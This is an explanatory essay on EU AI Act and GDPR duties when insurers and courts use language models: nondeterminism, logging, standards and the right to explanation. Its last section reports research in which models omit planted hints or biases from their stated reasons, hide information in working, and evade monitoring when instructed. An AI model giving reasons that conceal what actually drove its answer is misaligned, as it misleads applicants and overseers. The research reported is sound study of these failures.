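
Setting the temperature to zero usually does not guarantee that a model will give the same answer when it runs on the same file again. Many developers assume it does, and so believe they can do without a full record of outputs.

Temperature controls how much randomness the software uses when it picks the next token. The network gives each possible token *i* a score *zᵢ*, and at temperature *T* the software turns the scores into probabilities:

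P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If "decline" scores 5, "accept" scores 4 and every other token scores far lower, "decline" has a probability of about 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. Its probability approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. At zero, the software picks the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random, so the same scores would always give the same text.

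The scores, however, are not always the same, because computers round numbers. A machine that keeps three significant digits, for example, can get two different results when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Graphics processors keep more digits, but a language model performs billions of additions for each token, and their order can vary.

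The model's output varies largely because servers process several customers' requests together in batches. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab traced the problem to this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). The software splits up its sums differently for large and small batches, so the token scores in an applicant's case can differ in the last digits depending on how many other people are using the server. This matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. It can then change which one the model picks, and the model generates all later text from that choice.

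To measure the effect, they asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the team rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the repeatable version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

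"Queens" and "New York City" are both true, and an underwriter would not mind that variation. But when a model writes out its working first, a harmless early difference can grow over thousands of tokens. For *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Jiayi Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature zero, changing only the type and number of processors and the batch size. The accuracy of one small reasoning model varied by up to 9%, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens.

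In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme took 500 disputes from real cases and repeatedly asked three leading models of the time which side should win. Even at temperature zero, each model sometimes gave different answers to the same question. Those models are now obsolete, and the questions were hard. But a better model does not remove the cause that He's team found, because it is in the software that runs the model. A better model may have fewer near-ties on easy files, though insurers and courts also have to decide the hard ones.

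An insurer that runs an open model on its own machines can get repeatable outputs if it keeps the hardware and software versions fixed and uses a serving mode designed for repeatability. Widely used serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang have added such modes, though they are slower. A customer who reaches a model over the internet generally cannot control batching and should assume that a rerun may give a different output.

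Reruns can still show that a result depended partly on chance. If the model recommends refusal in 12 runs out of 20, the insurer ought to know that before it sends the applicant a letter. Twenty identical results don't rule chance out, because a file on which the model recommends acceptance one time in ten would still produce twenty refusals in a row about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Some vendors also return the probability of each token, which can reveal in a single run that the recommendation nearly went the other way. This works poorly when the model writes out its working first, because the working may already have settled the matter, leaving the probability of "decline" close to 100%.

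### When the vendor retires the model

Reruns are possible only while the model is available. OpenAI gave developers access to a preview of GPT-4.5 for less than five months, from February to July 2025, which is shorter than the six months for which the AI Act requires logs. Most models stay available longer, but an applicant may ask about a refusal two years after it happened. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the parameters of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This keeps a later investigation possible in principle, but it does not give an insurer access to the old model.

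Once a model is no longer available, the insurer can still read its inputs and outputs, but can't remove the depressive episode from the file and rerun the model to see whether the recommendation changes. Running the altered file through the successor model would only show how the successor behaves.

The most dependable solution is to run such tests before the refusal letter goes out and store the results with the log. This takes a few extra runs for each refused applicant, and nothing the vendor does later can affect the results. An insurer with its own copy of an open model can run the tests at any time. If neither option is possible, the written contract with the model's supplier should guarantee a long notice period and some access afterwards.

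A provider that replaces the model must also assess the system's conformity again if the change is a "substantial modification". That means a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. The provider can therefore plan for a new model in that first assessment, and Article 13(3)(c) requires the instructions to list any changes it has determined in advance. A plan that names the tests a new model must pass, and the results that count as a pass, has a fair chance of being accepted, but merely stating that the model may change is not planning for it. An insurer that swaps the model inside a tool it bought may itself become the provider under Article 25(1)(b).

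### Reconstructing a decision and explaining it

In the asthma example, a complete log would show an inspector what the model received, the reasons it wrote, and that the underwriter opened two letters before approving the recommendation. Every entry would be correct, but the log would not show that the recommendation depended on the depressive episode.

The log is sometimes enough to explain a refusal. If the extracted text has "history of asthma" where the doctor wrote "no history of asthma", or if the tool retrieved a guideline that the insurer had withdrawn, the log shows a fault that very likely explains the refusal. The log can also rule out explanations. If it shows that the tool never fetched the current guideline, the insurer cannot truthfully tell the applicant that the tool applied it. All these faults are in the ordinary software around the model, where people can follow each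 step. They cannot follow the steps inside the model, because the log records only its input and output.

Explaining that part requires experiments, and the experiments require the log. To test whether the depressive episode changed the outcome, someone must repeat the original run with exactly the same text, instructions and settings, except for the mention of the episode. If the insurer kept only a summary of the file, the test would use a different input from the original run.

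### How long to keep the logs

A full log of the life insurer's tool contains the applicant's whole medical file. Article 5 of the GDPR allows the insurer to hold only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs them. Health data also require special protection. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, "unless provided otherwise" in other law, in particular data protection law.

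The conflict is small during those six months, because the law requires the insurer to keep the log. Keeping it longer is harder to justify, but an insurer that deletes everything after six months cannot answer an authority that inspects it a year later, and it loses its own evidence if the applicant sues. The GDPR accepts the defence of legal claims as a reason to keep data, so the period in which a claim remains possible is a reasonable guide. In Germany the ordinary limitation period is three years from the end of the year, so a refusal in February 2028 could lead to a claim until the end of 2031. The chance that old files might help improve the tool would not justify keeping them that long. Insurers must also keep the logs as part of their documentation under financial services law, which may set its own periods.

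The insurer can reduce this conflict by keeping the medical file in one place and logging only a reference to it and a hash, a short code that software calculates from a document. If anyone changes a single letter of the document, the hash no longer matches, so the insurer can prove which version the model read without copying forty pages into every log entry. But nobody can recover a document from its hash. If the insurer deletes the medical file before the log, it can still prove that the model read a document but can't show what the document said, so the file and the log need the same deletion date.

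The insurer can also replace names with codes, encrypt the content separately from the technical events, and let only a few people read it. It must find out what copies the software vendor and the model's maker keep, and for how long. The log contains data about the underwriter too, such as how long they spent on each file. This can show that a review was real, but a manager could also use it to push staff to work faster. Article 26(7) requires an employer to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Workers will want to know what the log records about them.

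### The state of the standards

The Act leaves technical detail to European standards, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing at the European Commission's request. A system that follows a standard gains a presumption of conformity only once the EU's Official Journal lists that standard. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, authorities then have to prove that the system does not comply.

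Only the quality-management standard, EN 18286, has gained legal effect under the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC announced its publication in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), and it took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard is of limited use to an insurer that builds its own tool, because Article 17(4) treats financial institutions as meeting most of the quality-management duty if they comply with the governance rules for their sector.

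Logging will have two standards, and *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains how they divide the work under a 1991 agreement between the international and European standards bodies. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical content. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and links it to the AI Act, and only the European standard contains the annex needed for the presumption of conformity. Both were unfinished in June 2026, when the international text had reached its final draft and the European text had just gone out for comment.

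According to its contents list and scope, the European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has clauses on levels of traceability, on choosing which events to log and reviewing that choice, on storage and retention, and on privacy. It groups the events by the purposes in Article 12, so it too has no separate heading for reconstructing a decision about one person. The draft applies to every sector, so a provider will probably still have to work out for itself what an underwriting log needs.

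The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is further behind. The German standards institute, DIN, published it for comment in August 2026, and the consultation ended on 7 October, according to DIN's catalogue. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is more detailed than Article 14. It lists separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and a clause on support for interpreting outputs. It also has a clause on testing for automation bias, whereas the Act requires only that people remain aware of it.

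Transparency is the least settled of the three. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists it as part 2 of the series, prEN 18229-2, but a DIN project page gives that number to accuracy and robustness, so it is safer to search for the draft by title. The transparency draft matters most for explanation because it could settle how much a provider must do to make a language model's output interpretable.

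The first standard went to public consultation in late October 2025 and was listed in the Official Journal just under a year later. At that pace, the logging standard would be ready around May 2027 and the oversight standard around August, a few months before the high-risk rules apply. The committees have missed earlier deadlines, so a provider would be unwise to wait. Until the standards are ready, Article 17(1)(e) requires the provider to set out how else it will meet the requirements. The drafts are a sensible starting point, though they may change.

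The texts are also hard to access, partly because the draft on oversight costs at least 105 euros in Germany. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law, but the ruling does not open up the committees that write them. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). Companies that sell AI systems can send experts to these committees through their national standards bodies. Refused applicants are unlikely to take part, although the committees are deciding how much of a refusal anyone will later be able to reconstruct.

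## What the deployer must tell the affected person under the AI Act

If an underwriter really decides an application, the refusal falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, and the applicant probably cannot demand information about the logic involved. Article 86 of the AI Act may still entitle her to an explanation. The European Commission's 2021 proposal included no such right. According to *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), a paper from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, the Commission expected testing, risk management and human oversight to prevent most harmful decisions, and traceable systems to help people challenge the rest. Negotiators later added the right, with little discussion of its implications.

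### Which decisions the right covers

Article 86 covers a decision "taken by the deployer on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not contain the word "solely", so an insurance applicant has the right to an explanation even if an underwriter studied the file for an hour, as long as the system's recommendation helped to determine the result. The European Commission's online summary is narrower, referring to decisions "made by" high-risk systems, but it is not binding.

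It is less clear how much the output must influence the decision. Recital 171 describes a decision based "mainly" on the output, so an insurer could argue that the recommendation was only one of several considerations. But a recital cannot add a condition that is not in the article, so the insurer should assume that Article 86 applies if the underwriter read a recommendation to refuse and then refused. If the model recommended acceptance and the underwriter refused anyway, the refusal was hardly based on the output. The same is true if the underwriter never opened the recommendation, which the insurer could prove from its log.

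The words "taken by the deployer" leave a possible gap. Suppose a specialist firm runs the model and sells the insurer a finished risk assessment. The firm is the deployer, but the insurer takes the decision, so on a literal reading neither owes the applicant an explanation. Nizioł (2025), in *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure*, would apply the reasoning of the SCHUFA judgment here and treat the assessment as a decision if it clearly influences the final result. The Court of Justice developed that reasoning in response to the same kind of gap in the GDPR.

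The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, "in a way that they consider" harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Nizioł takes "they consider" to mean that the person's own assessment of the harm is enough, and concludes that the right can apply to almost every decision made with a high-risk system. Whether the decision's effects are significant is still judged objectively. AlgoSoc reads the phrase as exempting deployers from explaining systems with an insignificant influence, such as those that index documents. Nizioł's reading fits the words better. It also makes practical sense, because an applicant who suspects discrimination often needs the explanation to find out whether she is right.

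Nizioł also argues that companies can request explanations under Article 86. This makes no difference to life insurance, where Annex III covers only the assessment of natural persons. But a company that loses a lawsuit could ask about the court's drafting tool.

### What the explanation must contain

The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. To explain the system's role, the life insurer would tell the applicant which documents the model read, whether it only summarised them or also recommended a result, what result it recommended, if any, and what the underwriter did next. The log should contain all of this information.

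The AI Act does not define the main elements of a decision. Nizioł borrows a list from Polish administrative law: the legal basis, the decision itself, and the factual and legal reasons. The list is easy to adapt for an insurer, even though insurers do not issue administrative decisions. The underwriting guideline replaces the legal basis, and the relevant entries in the medical file provide the factual reasons.

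It is harder to say whether the insurer must also explain the model's recommendation. In the asthma example, the insurer could truthfully write that the model recommended refusal and that the underwriter agreed because of a recent hospital admission for asthma. On a narrow reading, this is enough, because the underwriter made the decision and Article 86 refers to the system's "role", whereas the GDPR refers to the "logic involved".

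However, the model would have recommended acceptance without the depressive episode. If the underwriter would then have accepted the applicant, the episode determined the outcome, yet the letter does not mention it. Recital 171 requires an explanation that gives people a basis for exercising their rights, and this applicant cannot contest something she doesn't know about. On the better reading, therefore, the insurer must explain what produced the recommendation whenever it substantially influenced the decision. The narrow reading remains arguable, and insurers that cannot explain their models have a reason to prefer it.

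### How the right relates to the GDPR

| | Article 15(1)(h) GDPR | Article 86 AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An automated decision under Article 22(1) | A significant decision based on a high-risk system's output, which the person considers harmful; a human may have taken part |
| Who can ask | The data subject | Any affected person, arguably including a company |
| Who must answer | The controller | The deployer |
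| Content | The logic involved, and the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Exceptions | Restrictions by law (Article 23); unfounded or excessive requests (Article 12(5)); secrets and other people's rights, weighed case by case | Exceptions or restrictions in EU or national law; no right to the extent that other EU law already gives it |
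| Deadline | One month, which the controller can extend by two | None stated |

Article 86 contains no procedure for handling trade secrets. An insurer will probably invoke them anyway, perhaps under a national law that relies on Article 86(2). Such a law must comply with EU law, so a general exclusion like the one the Court rejected in Dun & Bradstreet would be risky.

Under Article 86(3), the right applies only "to the extent" that EU law does not already provide it. An insurer cannot use this to avoid both laws, because if it tells the applicant that its refusal was not automated, it removes the main reason for saying that the GDPR already gives her an explanation. She can therefore cite both articles in one letter and leave the insurer to establish which applies.

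Commentators disagree about how much Article 86 adds. AlgoSoc considered its value limited because SCHUFA had already extended the GDPR's rules to some decisions that a human formally takes. It also suggested that people might find it easier to ask a court, under national law, for a system's documentation, logs and instructions. But it accepted that people can use Article 86 without suing, and that the article could fill a considerable gap where a system only assists a human. The later Dun & Bradstreet judgment did not fill that gap, because it concerned only automated decisions. Nizioł regards the article as a broader right that complements the GDPR.

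In life insurance the gap is probably large, because the GDPR's limit on automated decisions based on health data gives insurers a strong reason to have underwriters decide. The more the underwriters genuinely decide for themselves, the more applicants will depend on Article 86.

### When Article 86 starts to apply

Under Article 113, the AI Act applies from 2 August 2026 unless that article sets another date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on the wording of Article 113 it has applied since 2 August.

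The drafting supports this reading. Article 113 sets a separate date for Article 78, which is also in Chapter IX, so the legislators could have done the same for Article 86. An earlier version of the clause they amended, shown in Osborne Clarke's comparison, set a later date for Article 6(1) "and the corresponding obligations in this Regulation". The new version drops that phrase and names only the three sections. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes more generally that obligations the amendments do not specifically address keep their original dates.

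The opposing argument is that Article 6, which makes a system high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III. Until it applies, no insurance tool is legally high-risk, so Article 86 covers none of them. Applying Article 86 earlier would also be odd, because deployers would have to explain systems whose providers did not yet have to supply logs or instructions. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) treats the provisions on high-risk systems as a whole as moved to December 2027. A supporter of the literal reading could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", which anyone can already consult. The European Commission's page on Article 86 gives the current text but no application date.

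Article 111(2) may make this dispute less important, because it exempts older systems whose design stays the same. In the amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the cut-off is "the date of application of Chapter III", which for Annex III systems most naturally means 2 December 2027. The exemption covers "this Regulation" as a whole, not just Chapter III, and applies to all operators, including deployers.

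Every tool that insurers use today was in service before December 2027, so an insurer can argue that Article 86 does not bind it yet, even if the article is in force, and will not bind it in 2028 if the tool's design stays the same. The wording supports this argument more clearly than the purpose of the exemption does. Recital 39 presents the exemption mainly as a way to spare providers new requirements and certification for products they already sell, which has little to do with telling an applicant why an insurer refused her.

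An applicant refused today should therefore rely mainly on the GDPR and also cite Article 86. The exemption for the court's drafting tool would end by 2 August 2030, because the amendment kept that deadline for systems intended for public authorities.

### Notice and the fundamental-rights assessment

Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them, because people who don't know that a model was used are unlikely to ask about its role. The insurer must tell all applicants, whether it accepts or refuses them, without waiting to be asked. Under Recital 93, the notice should also describe the system's purpose and the type of decision, and mention the right to an explanation.

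Article 26(11) is in Section 3 of Chapter III, so it applies only from December 2027. If Article 86 already applies, people have had a right to an explanation since August 2026 but no matching right to be told they can use it.

Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. Most of them are public bodies or private companies that provide public services, but the article also covers companies that use systems for credit scoring or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The life insurer therefore has to carry out the assessment, but the private health insurer does not as long as its claims tool stays outside the high-risk category.

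The assessment must describe:

- the process in which the insurer will use the system, and how long and how often it will do so
- the groups of people likely to be affected, and the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what the insurer will do if a risk materialises, including how it will handle complaints

The insurer must send the results of its AI Act assessment to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when circumstances change. It may reuse parts of the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing. The AI Office must produce a template for the AI Act assessment.

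Article 27 gives the applicant no right to see the assessment and does not expressly require the insurer to consider whether it can explain its decisions. But an insurer can hardly describe how it will handle complaints without considering this. Before using the model on a real applicant, its staff could try to write truthful explanations of the model's recommendations for twenty old files, including some that mention psychiatric treatment. If they cannot, the insurer can still choose another tool.

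### Complaints and fines

Article 99(4) sets fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the obligations it lists. The list includes Article 26 but not Articles 27 or 86, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*.

| Breach | Maximum fine for a large company (the higher figure applies) |
|---|---|
| Failing to explain an automated decision (Article 15(1)(h) GDPR) | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover |
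| Failing to tell people that a high-risk system is in use (Article 26(11) AI Act) | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving an authority misleading information in reply to a request (Article 99(5) AI Act) | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Failing to explain a decision under Article 86 AI Act | Depends on national law |
| Failing to carry out the assessment under Article 27 AI Act | Depends on national law |

National law can penalise an insurer that ignores a request under Article 86. Article 99(1) originally required member states to set penalties for infringements and mentioned warnings and non-monetary measures, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99 Penalties* shows. Since July 2026 it has covered "any infringement" and expressly mentioned administrative fines, so a member state can fine the insurer, but the amount may differ from country to country.

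The AI Office has wider powers over the systems it supervises. Under the new Article 75c, it can fine infringements of any applicable provision at the 15-million-euro level, including provisions missing from the list. According to recital 31 of the amending regulation, this supervision covers systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, and deployers within that group. An insurer that uses another company's model remains under national supervision.

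The applicant can complain under Article 85 to the market surveillance authority, which for a life insurer is normally the national financial supervisor. The authority must take her complaint into account in its surveillance work, but Article 85 does not oblige it to decide her case. The GDPR gives her stronger remedies. A data protection authority must handle her complaint, and she can sue the authority if it does not. She can also claim compensation from the insurer under the GDPR, whereas the AI Act has no compensation article.

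Consumer organisations may be able to enforce the AI Act more effectively than individual applicants. Article 110, which has applied since 27 July 2026, adds the Act to the EU laws that qualified organisations can enforce through representative actions. Such an organisation could ask a court to order an insurer to stop sending all refused applicants the same uninformative letter, so that each applicant would not have to sue.

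### When the decision is a judgment

Judges usually have to give reasons whether or not they use software. National procedural law requires it, and so does the right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU Charter. A properly reasoned judgment should therefore already contain the main elements of the decision. Nizioł's list of legal basis, result, facts and legal reasons is close to the outline of such a judgment.

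Courts do not normally disclose in a judgment whether they used a tool to summarise the evidence, find the precedents or draft the reasoning. Article 86 could require them to do so. Article 86(3) would not remove that part of the right, because the ordinary duty to give reasons does not require a court to describe its software.

Article 86(2) lets member states restrict the right to an explanation, and they have good reason to protect the secrecy of judges' deliberations. A law could keep a judge's intermediate drafts confidential and still let the parties know that a model wrote the first one. A law that hid the tool's involvement altogether would be harder to justify.

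Answering a request after signing the judgment would be awkward for a judge, because many legal systems do not let judges add to their reasons later. The court could avoid this by stating the tool's role in the judgment. It should also tell the parties at the start of the case that it uses the tool, because Article 26(11) will require it to inform those who are natural persons.

If a judge adopts reasoning that a model drafted, it becomes the court's reasoning, and an appeal court can examine whether it supports the result without knowing how the model produced the text. This review still requires the judge to have considered the case independently, because otherwise nobody would have decided it before the appeal.

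## Whether a language model's stated reasons can be trusted

The easiest way for a life insurer to explain a refusal is to ask the language model why it recommended one. The model answers in seconds, in plain language, and cites the right pages of the medical file. If the answer is also true, the insurer has most of what Article 15 of the GDPR requires. The answer was false in the asthma example, but that example is invented. Researchers have run experiments to measure how often real models give reasons that leave out what influenced their answers.

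### Working before the answer, justification after it

Some tools have the model state its recommendation first and justify it afterwards. If the recommendation is "decline", the justification will then tend to support declining, whatever led the model to that recommendation.

Other tools have the model write out its reasoning before it makes a recommendation, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text can influence the recommendation. But the model can still use the entry about depression directly, whether or not the chain of thought mentions it. And if the model would recommend refusal after almost any chain of thought, the one it wrote did not produce the refusal.

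*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a model's written reasoning can mislead a reader. The model may reach its answer before it starts writing and then produce an argument for it. It may need the extra computation that writing more tokens allows, while the words describe something else. Or it may hide information in word choices that look innocent. For an insurer, the first problem is the most likely.

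The insurer often cannot read the full working anyway, because many vendors return only a summary. Vendors withhold the full text because competitors could train their own models on it, and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish the internal computation, the raw working, the processed version that a vendor releases and the explanation that a user sees. Each step away from the computation can lose or distort something. A summary may drop doubts and reversals and make the argument look more coherent than it was, though Li and colleagues did not measure how much a typical summary loses. A refusal letter based on a summary is a further step away, since the insurer edits it again for tone and length.

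### Planting a cue

Nobody can read the computation and compare it with the text, so researchers change the input in a way they control. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version of the test:

1. Ask the model a set of questions and keep those it answers correctly.
2. Ask them again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the working acknowledges that the hint influenced the answer.

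The score is

acknowledgement rate = (switched answers whose working acknowledges the hint) / (all switched answers).

If the hint changes 40 answers and is acknowledged in the working for 10 of them, the rate is 25%. The test uses open-ended questions because a model guessing among four options will sometimes pick the hinted one by chance.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they showed the models worked examples in which the correct option was always A. In another, they added a remark suggesting a particular answer. Accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations supported the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern or the remark.

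Those models were not trained to write long working, as some later models were. Anthropic researchers tested two of the later kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice exam questions. Young (2026) reports the main results in *Lie to Me*. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39%. Working that left out the hint was longer than working that acknowledged it, so length is not evidence that the stated reasons are faithful. Further training that rewarded correct results raised the rates of acknowledgement modestly, then stopped helping.

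Young then ran the same six kinds of hint on 12 open models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The lowest rates were for hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%) and hints that gave the user's opinion (53.9%). Underwriting files may contain similar material, such as a broker's covering note that predicts a refusal or an old letter showing that another insurer declined the applicant.

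In the same study, a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the working but only about 28.6% of the final answers. This method is imprecise, but the gap is very large. An insurer that stores only the final answer, or copies it into the refusal letter, may lose the only statement of what actually influenced it.

These percentages also depend on the scoring method. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. If a vendor claims that its model's reasons are "80% faithful", the insurer should ask what cues the vendor planted, in what kind of file, and how it decided what counted as an acknowledgement.

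### Medical questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. When the prompt ended with a hint naming a wrong option, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude 4.1 Opus mentioned it about half the time (51%). Developers train models to follow instructions, so it isn't very surprising that they followed the hint. It is more worrying that they often didn't mention it, because a doctor reading the explanation would then have seen only a medical argument.

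Another of their experiments is closer to the insurer's situation. Each model listed up to five reasons for its answer, each with a quotation from the question. The researchers blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed in only about 10% of these tests.

This does not prove that the other 90% of reasons were false. If four symptoms point to the same diagnosis, the model can still reach it with any one of them removed. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing single steps gives only a lower bound on each step's influence. But an applicant who receives a letter with five reasons would reasonably assume that each one counted against her, and the model's text doesn't show her which ones did.

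They also asked five doctors and ten lay people to rate the models' replies to 30 real patient questions. The doctors rated some models clearly higher than others, while the lay people rated them all about equally. Fifteen raters are too few for a firm conclusion, but most applicants are also lay people and may miss differences that an expert would notice.

Checking that the answer is correct also doesn't show whether the stated reasons produced it. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compared models on 150 medical exam questions and found that correct answers often came with less faithful reasons than incorrect ones. This may be because a model relies less on its written reasoning when it can produce the answer without it. The study also found that consistent answers, and agreement among models, can hide reasons constructed after the fact. An underwriter who confirms that a recommendation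 fits the guidelines therefore learns very little about what produced it.

### Sex, religion and ethnicity in loan decisions

Most insurance applications, unlike exam questions, have no correct answer. The best evidence on decisions about people comes from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models from 2025 on job applications, loan applications and university admissions. The researchers' software produced pairs of files that differed in one feature, such as the applicant's first name, and had the model decide both. They flagged a feature if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed. Merely repeating a fact from the file did not count as citing it.

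In one test, two versions of a loan application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one, citing the ratio of debt to income, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed that ratio. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed between versions.

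Five of the seven models approved more loans for women, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, without citing sex as a reason. A bias in favour of women would still be a problem for an insurer, because EU law has forbidden different individual premiums for men and women since December 2012, whichever sex benefits. Two of Google's Gemma models also approved more applications written in a formal tone. A model with this bias that read medical files would mostly be responding to the doctor's tone, not the applicant's.

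The effects are small, and in most pairs the decision did not change. The loan files were synthetic, and a changed name can carry signals besides sex or ethnicity, so the evidence that a bias exists is stronger than the evidence for its direction. But when such a feature did change a decision, the stated reasons usually presented the decision as financial, and no underwriter could have found the bias by reading them one file at a time.

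Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned ethnicity far more often. For one feature connected with race, it did so in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan cases it tended to note the applicant's background and call it irrelevant to the financial decision. Such a remark may be wrong, because a feature can affect the result even after the model's written reasoning dismisses it.

### Ordinary questions without hints

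Models might give more faithful reasons in normal use than in tests with planted hints or edited files. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasons without planting anything. They gave 15 leading models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and then the reverse, asking each question ten times. A model that consistently answers no to both must be wrong about one of them, and comparing the reasons it gives for each answer can reveal unfaithful reasoning.

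For example, when asked whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no and correctly cited the hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it usually answered no again, but gave as its reason that "south of" means little for places on different continents. The order of the two names seems to have influenced the answer, but neither explanation included it.

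GPT-4o-mini showed such patterns in about 13% of pairs, but DeepSeek-R1 did so in only 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning turned on, in 0.04%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also the model that acknowledged hints only 25% of the time. The two results are compatible because the 25% figure covers only answers that a hint had changed, while the 0.04% figure covers all pairs. Together they suggest that a good model seldom contradicts itself in this way on plain factual questions, but often fails to report an outside influence on its answer.

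The cause of the contradictions is uncertain. The wording of a question may affect which facts a model retrieves, and its written reasoning may then accurately show how it used them. However, the researchers found signs of the bias in the models' internal numbers before the models began writing out their reasoning. Comparing latitudes also leaves less room for argument than deciding whether a hospital admission fourteen months ago is "recent".

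### What developers report about the newest models

Newer models have replaced most of those in these experiments, but the developers' own reports do not show that the problem has gone away. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, states that Astra can control its working better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. These findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no evidence of hidden codes. The findings show that working can become less informative as models improve, but not that Astra would give false reasons for an ordinary insurance recommendation.

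Davies and Bearman compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026, and found that none reports a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic publishes scores for unfaithful thinking and continues to find some, though less in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon's written reasoning as harder to monitor than earlier models' but still legible and informative. It does not systematically report whether that reasoning is faithful.

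An insurer might ask a second model to check the first one's reasons. Li and colleagues tested a panel of three models on an easier task. They gave the panel analyses of security flaws in software, together with the code and the correct answer, and asked whether each analysis was right. For one of the models under review, the panel's verdicts were accurate 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. Across all three models under review, the panel marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Judging faithfulness is harder because the second model has only the text and no correct answer to compare it with.

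### The case for stated reasons

The strongest objection to the hint experiments is that leaving something out is different from stating something false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any explanation short enough to read omits most of a calculation with billions of steps, and a hint may change the answer even when the stated reasons also influence it substantially. This is a fair criticism of treating every omission as a lie. It helps the insurer less, because the applicant needs to know what changed the outcome to contest the refusal.

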